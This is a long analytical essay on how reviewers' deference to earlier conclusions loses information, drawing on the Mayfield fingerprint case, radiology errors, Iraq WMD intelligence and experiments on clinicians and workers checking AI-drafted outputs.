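The manager loses no accuracy by copying, since the correct approvals and justified rejections add up to 800 out of a thousand in each column. But people who read her signature as a second opinion are worse off. That the manager loses nothing explains much of the appeal of Raz's argument. The argument doesn't settle how a reviewer should behave, though, because Raz and Zagzebski ask what one person should believe, and a sign-off is supposed to give other people information.

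The two aims can conflict. If the investigator were right 85 percent of the time and the manager still 80 percent, he would be right about 59 percent of the time (0.17 ÷ 0.29) when her own reading pointed to the other cause, so she could sensibly believe him. But if she signed without mentioning her own reading, the next person would not learn of it. The calculation assumes that her evidence is equally strong every time. In practice, a log entry showing a disabled alarm should move her much more than a vague doubt.

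When several people sign in turn, more information can be lost. An *information cascade* occurs when each person reasonably follows the earlier decisions and so stops adding what they know themselves. Suppose the plant's director, who is also right 80 percent of the time alone, receives the report with both signatures, but reads the evidence as pointing to the alarm. If the two signatures are independent, they put the odds that the operator was to blame at 16 to 1. The director's reading cuts those odds to 4 to 1, so signing is still reasonable. The director would also have signed after reading the evidence the other way, so the company's head office learns nothing from the third signature.

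If the manager often copies, the director's reasoning rests on a false assumption. The first two signatures then support the operator theory by only about 5 to 1, and after taking the contrary reading into account, the director should be about 55 percent confident, not 80. The three signatures together provide little more evidence than the investigator's alone. Each signer could prevent this by recording their own view of the evidence before deciding to go along with the others.

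Two judges who tend to make the same mistakes, as two AI systems might, are not fully independent even if neither has seen the other's answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

### An early experiment with AI advice

The loss in the worked example also appeared in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), in experiments on predicting students' results. The AI was a simple statistical model, not a modern language model. In the first experiment, 47 participants rejected 48 percent of the deliberately reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. This difference was only just statistically significant. They rejected about 10 percent of the unaltered predictions, however long they had.

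A second experiment with 479 people is more useful because one group worked without the model. Participants could also see three facts about each student, such as weekly study hours, that the researchers hid from the model. The model alone was right 60 percent of the time, and people alone were right 61.9 percent of the time. The groups who saw the model's predictions scored between 61 and 61.9 percent, so on average the predictions made almost no difference.

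As in the worked example, people who saw the model's prediction were right about as often overall as people working alone, but they caught fewer of the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong about a student and had low confidence, people working alone were right 61.8 percent of the time. People who had the same 25 seconds but also saw the model's prediction were right 37.5 percent of the time, the drop one would expect if they had copied the model in about two-fifths of those cases and judged alone in the rest. Another group, which also saw a label when the model's confidence was low, was right 43.8 percent of the time.

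Rastogi and colleagues call this anchoring bias. Collins repeats his objection here, since the researchers had again told people that the model was 85 percent accurate. To avoid doing worse when the model was wrong, people would have had to ignore it entirely in those cases, which would have been unreasonable given what they had been told. He adds that the advice helped them when the model was right. The figures support his objection, because someone who is right about 62 percent of the time and believes an adviser is right 85 percent of the time should usually follow the adviser, even against their own guess. These participants overruled the model more often than those figures justify.

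Collins thinks people more often make the opposite mistake and stray too far from good advice. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. His objection to the word "bias" seems right for participants whose only task was to get the answer. It is less reassuring for anyone who planned to use their answers to check the model, because an honest mistake about the model's accuracy lets wrong predictions through just as surely as a bias does.

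### A test for justified reliance

A reviewer might agree with nearly all reports because nearly all of them are right, so how often she agrees does not show whether her reliance is justified. A better test is whether she relies less on a report when it is wrong or its evidence is weak.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers a simple model that makes part of this question precise. It uses two rates. The *hit rate*, H, is how often a person who would have been wrong accepts correct advice. The *false alarm rate*, F, is how often a person who would have been right accepts wrong advice. If the person alone is right with probability p and the adviser with probability q, her accuracy with advice is:

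pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

The first term covers cases where both are right, the second covers cases where she is right and rejects the adviser's wrong answer, and the third covers cases where the adviser corrects her. When p and q are both 0.8, the formula reduces to 0.8 + 0.16 × (H − F). The manager who copies 70 percent of the time has a hit rate (H) and a false alarm rate (F) of 0.7, so H − F is zero and her accuracy stays at 80 percent. If she still accepted 70 percent of the good corrections but only 20 percent of the bad ones, her accuracy would rise to 88 percent, and she would catch 64 percent of the wrong reports instead of 24 percent.

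By this standard, the lawyers who rolled loaded dice did badly. So did the participants in Englich and Rost's shoplifting study, whose sentences did not depend on the strength of the arguments. Rastogi and colleagues' participants did better, rejecting the reversed predictions several times as often as the unaltered ones, but they still accepted many errors that similar people working alone had avoided.

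Testing reviewers this way requires some reports known to be wrong, with mistakes that a competent person could find in the record. It also requires a comparison group that judges the record without seeing the report. Otherwise, a high approval rate for wrong reports might only mean that the mistakes were hard to find. In a separate test, researchers could keep a correct conclusion but remove half the evidence for it. A careful reviewer should then become less confident, even though the conclusion is still true.

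A manager who defers without opening the file will fail both versions, because nothing in the file can affect her decision. Her trust may still be reasonable if the investigator has a good record that someone has independently checked, and if she would trust him less if that record got worse. In that case, she should write on the report that she relied on him and did not examine the evidence.

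## What happens when experts check other experts' findings

Fingerprint examiners, radiologists and intelligence analysts work with conclusions that other experts have already reached. In each profession, there have been cases where several competent people accepted a wrong conclusion before anyone corrected it. The later experts may have relied on the first expert's judgment, or the evidence may have been so misleading that each of them would have made the same mistake alone. It is rarely possible to tell which happened from the history of a case, and few researchers have run experiments to find out.

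### The fingerprint on the detonator bag

On March 11, 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van, and two days later the FBI received images of 14 fingerprints from the investigation. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2006), in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*, reconstructed what the FBI did with one of the prints from the bag.

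An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked features on the print, and a computer searched for similar ones in databases covering more than 47 million people. It returned lists of up to 20 candidates. The fourth candidate on one list was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whom police had arrested as a teenager. The man who had left the print was not in the databases. Because the program looks for the closest patterns, a search of so many prints can turn up a confusingly similar one from the wrong person.

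Green did not know Mayfield's name when he compared the prints. He began to think the fourth candidate matched, and showed it to his unit chief, Michael Wieners, who said it looked good. Green then finished his examination, decided that the prints matched and, as was normal practice, stopped comparing the other candidates on the list.

FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, who knew that a colleague had already declared a match. Massey waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints, and on March 19 he agreed with Green. Wieners then discussed the comparison with both men. The upper left part of the print did not correspond to Mayfield's finger, and Wieners later said this area had given him "heartburn from the get-go". But before completing his own examination, he accepted Green's explanation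 that it came from a separate touch.

Two more examiners looked at the prints informally. One found the comparison too difficult to complete in the time he had. The other saw clear details in the upper left that did not match Mayfield, and he did not think they came from a separate touch. He also ran out of time and returned the prints to Green. He said he might have mentioned his concerns in a passing conversation. Another unit chief then gave the written report a "peer review" and an "administrative review", neither of which examined the basis for the match. Counting the people involved would therefore exaggerate how much checking took place.

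The FBI began watching Mayfield around the clock. On April 13 it learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared his prints with the one on the bag and reached a negative result. Two days later, without finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed, the FBI Laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident". Wieners flew to Madrid on April 21 to explain the identification, and the Spanish laboratory agreed to look again.

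The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6. The court appointed an independent fingerprint expert, Kenneth Moses, who concluded on May 19 that the print was Mayfield's. That day, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had identified the print as that of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on May 24. The FBI said at first that the print was of no value for identification, but in July it issued a report identifying the print as Daoud's.

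### Why four examiners agreed

Green, Massey, Wieners and Moses all endorsed the false match partly because the prints were very alike. Examiners compare "points", the places where a ridge ends or splits. Ten of the points that led the FBI to Mayfield later helped other FBI examiners identify Daoud. The Office of the Inspector General found no systematic study of how often such similarity occurs, but anecdotal reports suggested that it was extremely rare. With prints this similar, the four examiners might have made the same mistake even if they had never spoken to one another. Such errors are called *correlated errors*.

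The similarity between the prints only partly explains the mistake. After finding about ten points in common, the examiners began to see further features in the blurred print because Mayfield's clear one suggested them. The Inspector General's investigators later checked these features against the prints of Daoud, the man who had really touched the bag. None of the tiniest details the examiners had relied on, such as individual pores and the edges of ridges, corresponded to anything in his prints. The examiners had apparently mistaken smudges for features of the finger. This is good evidence that a possible answer can change how an expert perceives the material being examined. However, the influence came from a candidate's fingerprint, before there was any report to defer to.

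The FBI also had a "one discrepancy rule", under which a single difference between two prints ruled out a match unless the examiner had a valid explanation for it. The examiners had an explanation for every difference. The Inspector General found most of these plausible individually, but thought that together they required too many rationalisations. Any reviewer who considers a report's awkward facts one at a time may overlook how many excuses they require in total. The plant manager might accept one excuse for a gap in the overflow report, but she should become suspicious if it needs five.

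It is much harder to say whether Green's conclusion influenced Massey. Massey declined to be interviewed, and the FBI had not required him to write down which features he used. Some members of an international panel that the FBI convened thought knowing the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the verification. The Inspector General found no "compelling evidence" that the verification procedure had discouraged Massey from disagreeing, largely because Moses, who had no FBI colleague he might offend by disagreeing, reached the same conclusion.

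That argument works better against social pressure than against anchoring. The court had appointed Moses to review the FBI's identification, so he also knew the FBI's conclusion before he began. If that knowledge drew him toward a match, his agreement can't show that Massey was free of the same influence. It is equally possible that neither man was anchored and both found the prints convincing.

The FBI's response to the Spanish result is clearer evidence of a different failure. The laboratory had a specific reason to reconsider, but it restated its confidence before asking what that reason was. The Inspector General thought the laboratory should first have learned the full basis of the disagreement, then given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position. He blamed the laboratory's overconfidence in its examiners' superiority.

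By April the examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim, had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute and had contacts with suspected terrorists. They had known none of this when they declared the match. Agents had looked into his background only because of the fingerprint. They found nothing that specifically linked him to the attacks, but his background made the identification seem more believable. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing machine advertisements.

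### What exposed errors leave out

Mayfield's case was not the only one of its kind. In *The Vision in "Blind" Justice* (2010), Dror and Cole report that further analysts had corroborated more than half of the fingerprint misidentifications they discuss, which were errors that had come to light. That proportion is a poor measure of how many false matches second examiners catch.

A laboratory that follows a rule like the FBI's cannot report a false match without a second signature, so any misidentification later exposed there will have been corroborated, no matter how good the verifiers are. Suppose that examiners at such a laboratory propose 100 false matches and their verifiers reject 95. The remaining five will all have a second signature, even though the verifiers caught most of the errors. The share of exposed errors with a second signature therefore depends partly on how many laboratories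 require one.

A misidentification usually comes to light only when something contradicts it, as when the Spanish police found Daoud. The count therefore also leaves out false matches that were never contradicted, and verifiers endorsed an unknown number of those. The exposed cases show that several experts can approve the same false match, but not how often they do. To measure that, a laboratory would have to record every disagreement between its examiners and verifiers, or plant false matches among the real cases. To show that the first conclusion had caused a mistake, it would also need a comparison group that had not seen that conclusion.

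### Experiments with planted conclusions

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) included a comparison group in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*. They gave 43 fingerprint experts the same six pairs of prints. Sixteen of the experts also received a worksheet supposedly containing an internationally recognised examiner's opinions from a real case, and a copy of an official report of his conclusions. Another 12 received conclusions attributed to an ordinary competent examiner. The remaining 15 saw only the prints.

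Experts who saw the earlier conclusions were more reluctant to declare a match, the opposite of what the Mayfield case might suggest. Since the three groups examined the same images, the difference is evidence that the added context changed expert judgments, provided the groups were otherwise alike. This kind of caution makes an examiner less likely to endorse a false match like Mayfield's, but more likely to reject a true one.

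The experts who saw the earlier conclusions made 4 errors, while the novices made 46. The novices were medical students with no training in fingerprints, and there were 86 of them, twice as many as the experts. The difference in errors shows that expertise helped, but not that seeing an earlier conclusion makes experts more accurate.

Experts may be less cautious in ordinary casework than they were in the study. It appeared five years after Mayfield's arrest, when the profession was well aware of the danger of endorsing a colleague's mistake. Experts in an experiment may also suspect a trick when given a famous examiner's answers. A verifier in a busy laboratory, where most proposed matches are presumably correct, has less reason to be suspicious.

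*Can knowledge of another person's decision bias fingerprint examinations?* (Huet, 2017) describes an experiment at Iowa State University. Huet planted a sheet in the room, supposedly left by a previous participant, that falsely said the prints matched. The sheet had no significant effect on whether participants declared a match. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and a sheet left by an unknown participant carries much less authority than a senior colleague's signed conclusion. Huet does not describe the participants as fingerprint experts.

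The sheet did make participants significantly more confident in their decisions when they agreed with it. Huet suggests that experts may express more confidence to the authorities when they confirm a colleague's decision. If a verifier's confidence rises in this way, a court that treats the two opinions as independent will count the first one twice. An organisation that tracked only how often verifiers agreed would not detect the rise in confidence.

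Neither experiment found that people simply adopted the earlier answer, which makes it hard to explain the Mayfield case by anchoring alone. The experiments support the weaker claim that a previous conclusion can affect a checker's confidence and willingness to commit to an answer, and that the direction of the effect can vary.

### Mistakes repeated from one scan to the next

Radiologists are usually interpreting a new scan, but they may have the report on the patient's last one beside them. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* describes comparison with earlier findings as essential when doctors are following a disease or its response to treatment. It also gives three names for the mistake of trusting an earlier report too much: "prior report bias", "alliterative error" and "satisfaction of report".

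The most detailed count comes from Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*. They studied 656 examinations from between 2002 and 2010 that involved a delayed diagnosis. Health Imaging, a trade news site, reports that the average delay was 251 days. Two radiologists reviewed each case and could assign it more than one type of error, which produced a total of 1,269. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, gives the most common types:

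| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed a visible abnormality | 42% |
| The radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others | 22% |
| The radiologist saw the abnormality but attributed it to the wrong cause | 9% |
| The abnormality was outside the area of interest | 7% |
| The radiologist relied uncritically on a previous report | 6% |
| The radiologist did not consult earlier images | 5% |

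About 76 of the 1,269 errors (6%) came from trusting the earlier report. Radiologists made nearly as many by failing to consult the earlier images, so telling them to ignore a patient's history would be a poor remedy. A radiologist could make both mistakes in the same case.

The paper's title refers to another result, that radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination in 30 percent of the cases. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, gives the number as 196. Uncritical reliance on earlier reports could account for at most about two-fifths of these repeated misses, even if all 76 errors of that kind occurred among the 196 cases.

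Chance and difficulty might explain many of the others. In its coverage of an earlier presentation of the study, Diagnostic Imaging (2010) reports Kim's estimate from the medical literature that radiologists make errors on as many as 33 percent of abnormal scans. A radiologist who had never seen the earlier report might therefore have missed about as many of these diagnoses. The figure would probably be higher, if anything, because an abnormality that one radiologist has missed is probably harder to see than most. The comparison is rough, but it means that a 30 percent rate of repetition is not by itself evidence of copying.

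The cases were not a random sample either. Diagnostic Imaging says they came from difficult-case conferences and from Kim's own files. The two reviewers also had to infer from the file why each mistake had happened, which is difficult once someone knows the right diagnosis. Brady cites a study of old mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Radiologists found signs of cancer in 41 percent of the images when they did not know about the later findings, and in 75 percent when they did.

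Individual cases have the same weakness. *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* describes a patient whose three successive X-rays clearly showed a round structure that radiologists misinterpreted each time. The paper attributes the first mistake to simple misjudgment and the next two to the influence of the earlier reports. This is plausible, but the only evidence for it is that the mistake recurred. The later radiologists might have thought the structure harmless for the same reason the first one did.

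A better sign of influence would be more agreement than independent experts normally reach. Brady describes a study in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic scans without knowing the original interpretations. They had major disagreements with 26 percent of their colleagues' reports and 32 percent of their own earlier reports. If a department's second readers almost never disagree with the first, the first reports are probably influencing them, although the radiologists might be exceptionally consistent.

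An earlier finding can also mislead a radiologist when it is correct. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* describes a patient who had several scans after surgery for colon cancer. The radiologist compared a small nodule in his lung with the previous scan only, and reported no change. Comparing all the scans showed that the nodule had been growing gradually, and it turned out to be a metastasis. The growth from one scan to the next may have been too small to notice.

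### Estimates built on earlier estimates

Intelligence analysts can lose information in a similar way when they base a new judgment on an old one without carrying over its uncertainty, a problem known as *layering*. Suppose a conclusion depends on three steps, each 80 percent likely if the previous one is true. The conclusion is then only about 51 percent likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), assuming it can't be true any other way. An analyst who treats the first two steps as established will report it as 80 percent likely. This can happen without anyone misreading a report, if an analyst leaves out the word "probably" when repeating an earlier finding.

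In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, searchers did not find the weapons. In 2005, the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction reported to the president on how the agencies had reached these judgments.

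The chemical weapons judgment relied heavily on satellite images. Analysts had come to associate a certain type of tanker truck with chemical weapons. When they saw such trucks at suspect sites, they took them as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical munitions, and took the apparent movements as a sign that it had resumed its weapons programme. The final judgment was only as strong as the original assumption about the trucks, which could also have had an innocent purpose. Analysts also noticed more activity at these sites than before, but did not realise that this might have been because the United States was photographing the sites more often.

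For biological weapons, the agencies relied mainly on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories. American officers had almost no direct access to him. Some intelligence officials came to doubt his reliability, but their leaders did not tell the policymakers who were using his claims. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that a second source, who seemed to support Curveball, was a fabricator. But it did not withdraw his earlier reporting, which still appeared in the October estimate, so an analyst who read only the reports would have thought that two credible sources supported the claim.

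The commission had strong evidence, from documents and interviews, that warnings existed and did not reach later readers, but it could not establish what analysts would have concluded if they had received every warning. Iraq had possessed chemical and biological weapons and had deceived inspectors about them, and after the 1991 Gulf War the agencies had found that they had underestimated its nuclear work. Analysts who started afresh in 2002 might still have suspected the worst, though probably with less confidence.

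Some analysts did not adopt the prevailing view, although they too had seen the earlier assessments. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed that the evidence showed a renewed nuclear weapons programme. Energy Department experts thought the aluminium tubes that the CIA linked to uranium enrichment were more likely meant for conventional rockets. The October estimate included these objections, so its readers could see that experts disagreed about the nuclear evidence, but they had no comparable warning about Curveball.

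## Experiments on people approving AI-written drafts

Few experiments on AI-written drafts include a control group that works without the draft. As a result, they can usually measure how many errors people approve, but not how many of those errors the same people would have made on their own. Langenburg and colleagues included a control group that saw only the prints when they tested how earlier conclusions affected fingerprint experts.

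### Replies to patients

In the United States, patients often write to their doctors through an online portal, and some hospital systems use a language model to draft the replies. The doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this review process. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary written for clinicians, 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors, including false statements and harmful omissions.

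Each of the four faulty drafts went uncorrected by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. The average physician missed two-thirds of them. Only one corrected all four, and that may have been luck. If all 20 had the same one-in-three chance of correcting each draft, there would be a 22 percent chance that at least one of them corrected all four.

Ninety percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75 percent that they were safe to use and 70 percent that they were accurate. Such ratings are poor evidence of quality, because a physician who overlooks an error in a draft has no reason to rate it lower. A hospital that used a survey like this one to decide whether to keep the system would have found strong support for it.

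Biro and colleagues did not present any drafts as the work of a nurse or another doctor, so it is unknown whether physicians would have corrected more errors in a colleague's draft. If they would have corrected just as few, the problem would lie in how busy people read drafts and have little to do with AI.

None of the physicians answered the messages without a draft. Some of the errors they missed may reflect gaps in their knowledge, since a physician who doesn't realise that advice is out of date might well have given it without seeing it in a draft.

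### Checking one answer at a time

In many of the better-controlled experiments, people decide whether to approve a single answer, such as a number or a mark on a scan, instead of a piece of writing. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count both the wrong suggestions people accept and the correct ones they reject.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the workers had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. The first three were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. Everyone then judged the same seven figures, four of them wrong, and the researchers measured performance on those seven.

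Some workers could reject a figure outright, while others also had to type in the right value. The extra step made people reject fewer figures and accept more wrong ones. The preprint by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gives fuller results. Workers who had to type in a value also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66. The added effort apparently made people more willing to accept any figure, but no worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. This is still a problem if the check exists to stop errors. A reviewer who must document every objection but can approve with a signature has the same incentive to approve.

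Whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no difference to how people judged the next seven. This is surprising because, in earlier research that Beck and colleagues cite, people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Perhaps many workers overlooked the early errors and so had no reason to change their minds about the AI.

Half the workers could win a bonus of 75 pence, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate tenth, but this had no meaningful effect. The bonus was small, but many workers probably lacked knowledge more than motivation. They caught 82 percent of the errors that involved a garbled number, and about 77 percent of those that used a number from the wrong year or category. They caught 31 percent of the errors that required them to understand the definitions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen.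 One figure was correct, but recognising this required knowledge of how companies account for emissions from the electricity they buy. Only 21 percent of the workers accepted it.

The strongest predictor of a worker's performance was their general attitude to AI, which 1,230 of them had described in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This doesn't establish that sceptics make better reviewers, because the task favoured rejecting figures. Four of the seven were wrong, so a worker who rejected them all without looking would have scored 57 percent, compared with 43 percent for one who accepted them all.

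The share of wrong figures can determine which reviewer is more accurate, as an invented example shows. One worker catches 70 percent of the wrong figures but also rejects 30 percent of the correct ones. Another catches 60 percent and rejects 20 percent. With Beck and colleagues' mixture of figures, the more suspicious worker is slightly more accurate, by 70 percent to 69. If only one figure in twenty were wrong, the more trusting worker would be more accurate, by 79 percent to 70. An organisation that chose sceptical reviewers for a reliable system might therefore catch a few more errors but make many needless corrections.

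Beck and colleagues had no group who read the tables without suggestions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared readings with and without software suggestions. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial detection software and once without. Ten scans had at least one false alarm, a mark where there was no aneurysm. In the readings with marks, the radiologists had to look at the marks before the original images.

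| Readers (three per group) | False alarms they rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without and with AI | Aneurysms they found, without and with AI | Specificity, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30, then 7 of 30 | 69%, then 100% | 81%, then 66% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30, then 14 of 30 | 97%, then 97% | 70%, then 79% |
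| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30, then 19 of 30 | 94%, then 97% | 88%, then 94% |

The residents gained the most from the software, since they found every aneurysm with its help. They also became much less sure that a false alarm was harmless, and recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 instead of 9. Their *specificity*, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. Some of them may have only changed their rating from "certainly not" to "likely not". The most experienced readers hardly changed their ratings.

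Whether finding more aneurysms justifies the residents' extra false alarms depends on how rare aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues say that about 2 percent of people have one, but at least half of the scans in the experiment showed one. In ordinary practice, each extra aneurysm that the software helped a resident find would come with many more false alarms than in the experiment.

A radiologist may recommend follow-up even if the software did not change her mind. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled to follow up a spot the software had marked for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Any reviewer who has to explain in writing why she overruled a machine could likewise go along with it without being persuaded.

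With three readers in each group, one unusually cautious resident could have shifted the results substantially. The researchers also chose scans on which the software had raised false alarms, not scans on which it had missed aneurysms, so the experiment mainly tests errors of commission. The readers' comments give some reason to worry about omissions as well. Many assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little and showed little concern about what it might have overlooked.

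Experience gave less protection in an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy, even among the very experienced. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats such experiments as a signal that needs confirmation, because they are small or simulate clinical work. Experts may also have found it easier to reject the aneurysm software's suggestions because it pointed to a particular spot they could check, whereas the mammography AI suggested a classification.

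An experiment with 223 health professionals offers more direct evidence that wrong suggestions cause errors. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved without advice. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10 percent or less. The drop in accuracy matters more here because it means some people gave up answers they would have got right.

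### Approving a piece of writing

Researchers find it harder to tell whether someone has accepted a written assessment than a single answer, because an assessment contains many claims and the reasons for them, and a reader can keep some of it and rewrite the rest. There is also less evidence on written assessments, and the studies differ so much that their results are difficult to combine.

In one trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. This suggests that hospitals cannot rely on training alone to make doctors catch a model's errors, though physicians without the training might have done worse.

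*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) is a review of 101 studies of AI-written medical reports. The reviewers rated 86 of the studies at high or serious risk of bias and none at low risk. They did not calculate an average for any outcome because the studies reported errors in such different ways.

One chest X-ray study in their review comes close to providing the comparison with humans that Biro and colleagues lacked. Experts accepted 70.5 percent of the AI reports and 73.3 percent of the radiologists' reports. The AI reports had missed findings in 18.5 percent of assessments, compared with 17.8 percent for the radiologists' reports. If those figures held elsewhere, a reviewer would have no strong reason to trust this system much less than a radiologist. But rating a report for a study is a different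 task from signing it as a doctor, and similar acceptance rates do not show whether reviewers would catch the AI's mistakes as often as a colleague's.

In another study, clinicians judged the AI report at least as good as the human one in 78 percent of cases from one set of chest X-rays but only 56 percent from a second set. Clinically significant errors remained in both. A department that tested a system on one group of patients could therefore badly misjudge how it would do with another.

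Drafts do not always save time. In a study of brain MRI scans, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 seconds to 53, but when the AI drafted the "impression" (the report's conclusion), radiologists spent longer editing and changed more of the text. This is mildly reassuring, since it means they were not just signing the drafts. It also suggests that a department that introduces drafts to save time may come under pressure to edit them less.

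In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.1 write a detailed critique, without a rating, of a paper that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had rejected in 2025. The paper's four original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8, on a scale where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. Four new people received the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

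Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique, with its long list of strengths and weaknesses, may have anchored all four reviewers near the borderline. Four ratings of one paper can't establish that. Randomly splitting the eight ratings into two groups of four would put the second group's ratings within a point of each other 21 percent of the time. The researchers also picked this paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much, so four new reviewers would probably disagree less even without seeing a critique.

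The two groups also differed in other ways. The original reviewers were supposed to assess the paper itself, and their ratings are from after the authors replied to them. Only two of the four new people opened the paper. Both rated it 5, as did one of the two who had not opened it.

When the researchers had ChatGPT rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8, well above any of the four human ratings, so the new group did not simply adopt the model's view. If the critique influenced the four, it may have done so through framing, by giving them the same list of points to weigh. The two who never opened the paper could learn only of flaws that ChatGPT had mentioned.

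A conference should not count these ratings as four independent opinions, because people who rely on the same critique may make correlated errors. Beck and colleagues warn of the same problem when several workers label data after seeing the same AI suggestion. All four new reviewers found their task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved their work. The fourth, who had read the paper, worried that the critique might be biased.

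### Good output that people leave unused

Outside simulations, clinicians discard much of the text AI drafts for them. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians who sent 919 messages in Dutch over 16 weeks. They ignored the draft and started from a blank reply 42 percent of the time. When they started from the draft, fewer than half of their final messages kept more than a tenth of its wording. Overall, only about one message in four kept that much.

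Some of this rejection was clearly sensible. One draft advised a patient to wait three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample. The clinician recommended four weeks for the patient's upcoming test, and offered further tests if the result was high. The study did not establish how many discarded drafts were good, so its figures can't be used to separate excessive distrust from sound judgment.

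*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same pattern more widely. Clinicians in pilot projects used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, although raters in other studies often judged AI replies to be as good as doctors' own or better. The drafts also tended to be longer than what clinicians write, which may lead busy doctors to write their own instead.

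These findings are compatible with those of Biro and colleagues. A doctor who deletes a draft can't pass on its wording, though reading it may still influence the answer. The risk is mainly in the drafts that doctors keep, and a low rate of use doesn't show that they check those drafts carefully. They may keep the drafts that look most convincing, which may not be the accurate ones.

A 2024 randomised trial suggests more strongly that people can underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians, some with access to a language model, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The researchers scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps they proposed. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.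 The model, GPT-4, scored 92 percent on its own, according to Sánchez.

The physicians would have done much better if they had copied the model's answers. They may have distrusted it or preferred their own first ideas. They may also have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did, in which case they never saw the answers that scored 92 percent. The trial measured written reasoning on prepared cases, where the model was given all the relevant facts, so its advantage might shrink with a real patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 improved physicians' performance, but only modestly.

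*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in a real-world randomised trial by comparing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A computer classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in how the two groups recorded the patient's history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. However, a few physicians could still have copied without affecting the overall comparison, and the comparison would not detect copying if the chatbot wrote much the same notes as the physicians would have written anyway.

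### Higher accuracy despite missed errors

AI support has improved detection in some large trials. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with nearly 106,000 participants. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under the standard system, in which two radiologists read each scan. Their reading workload fell by 44 percent. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detections did not come from flagging a larger share of healthy women.

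Colonoscopy trials had similar results. In one with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 54.8 percent of patients when software pointed out suspicious tissue during the examination, compared with 40.4 percent without it. The researchers in these trials tested whether detection improved overall, but did not plant wrong suggestions to see how many the doctors would accept.

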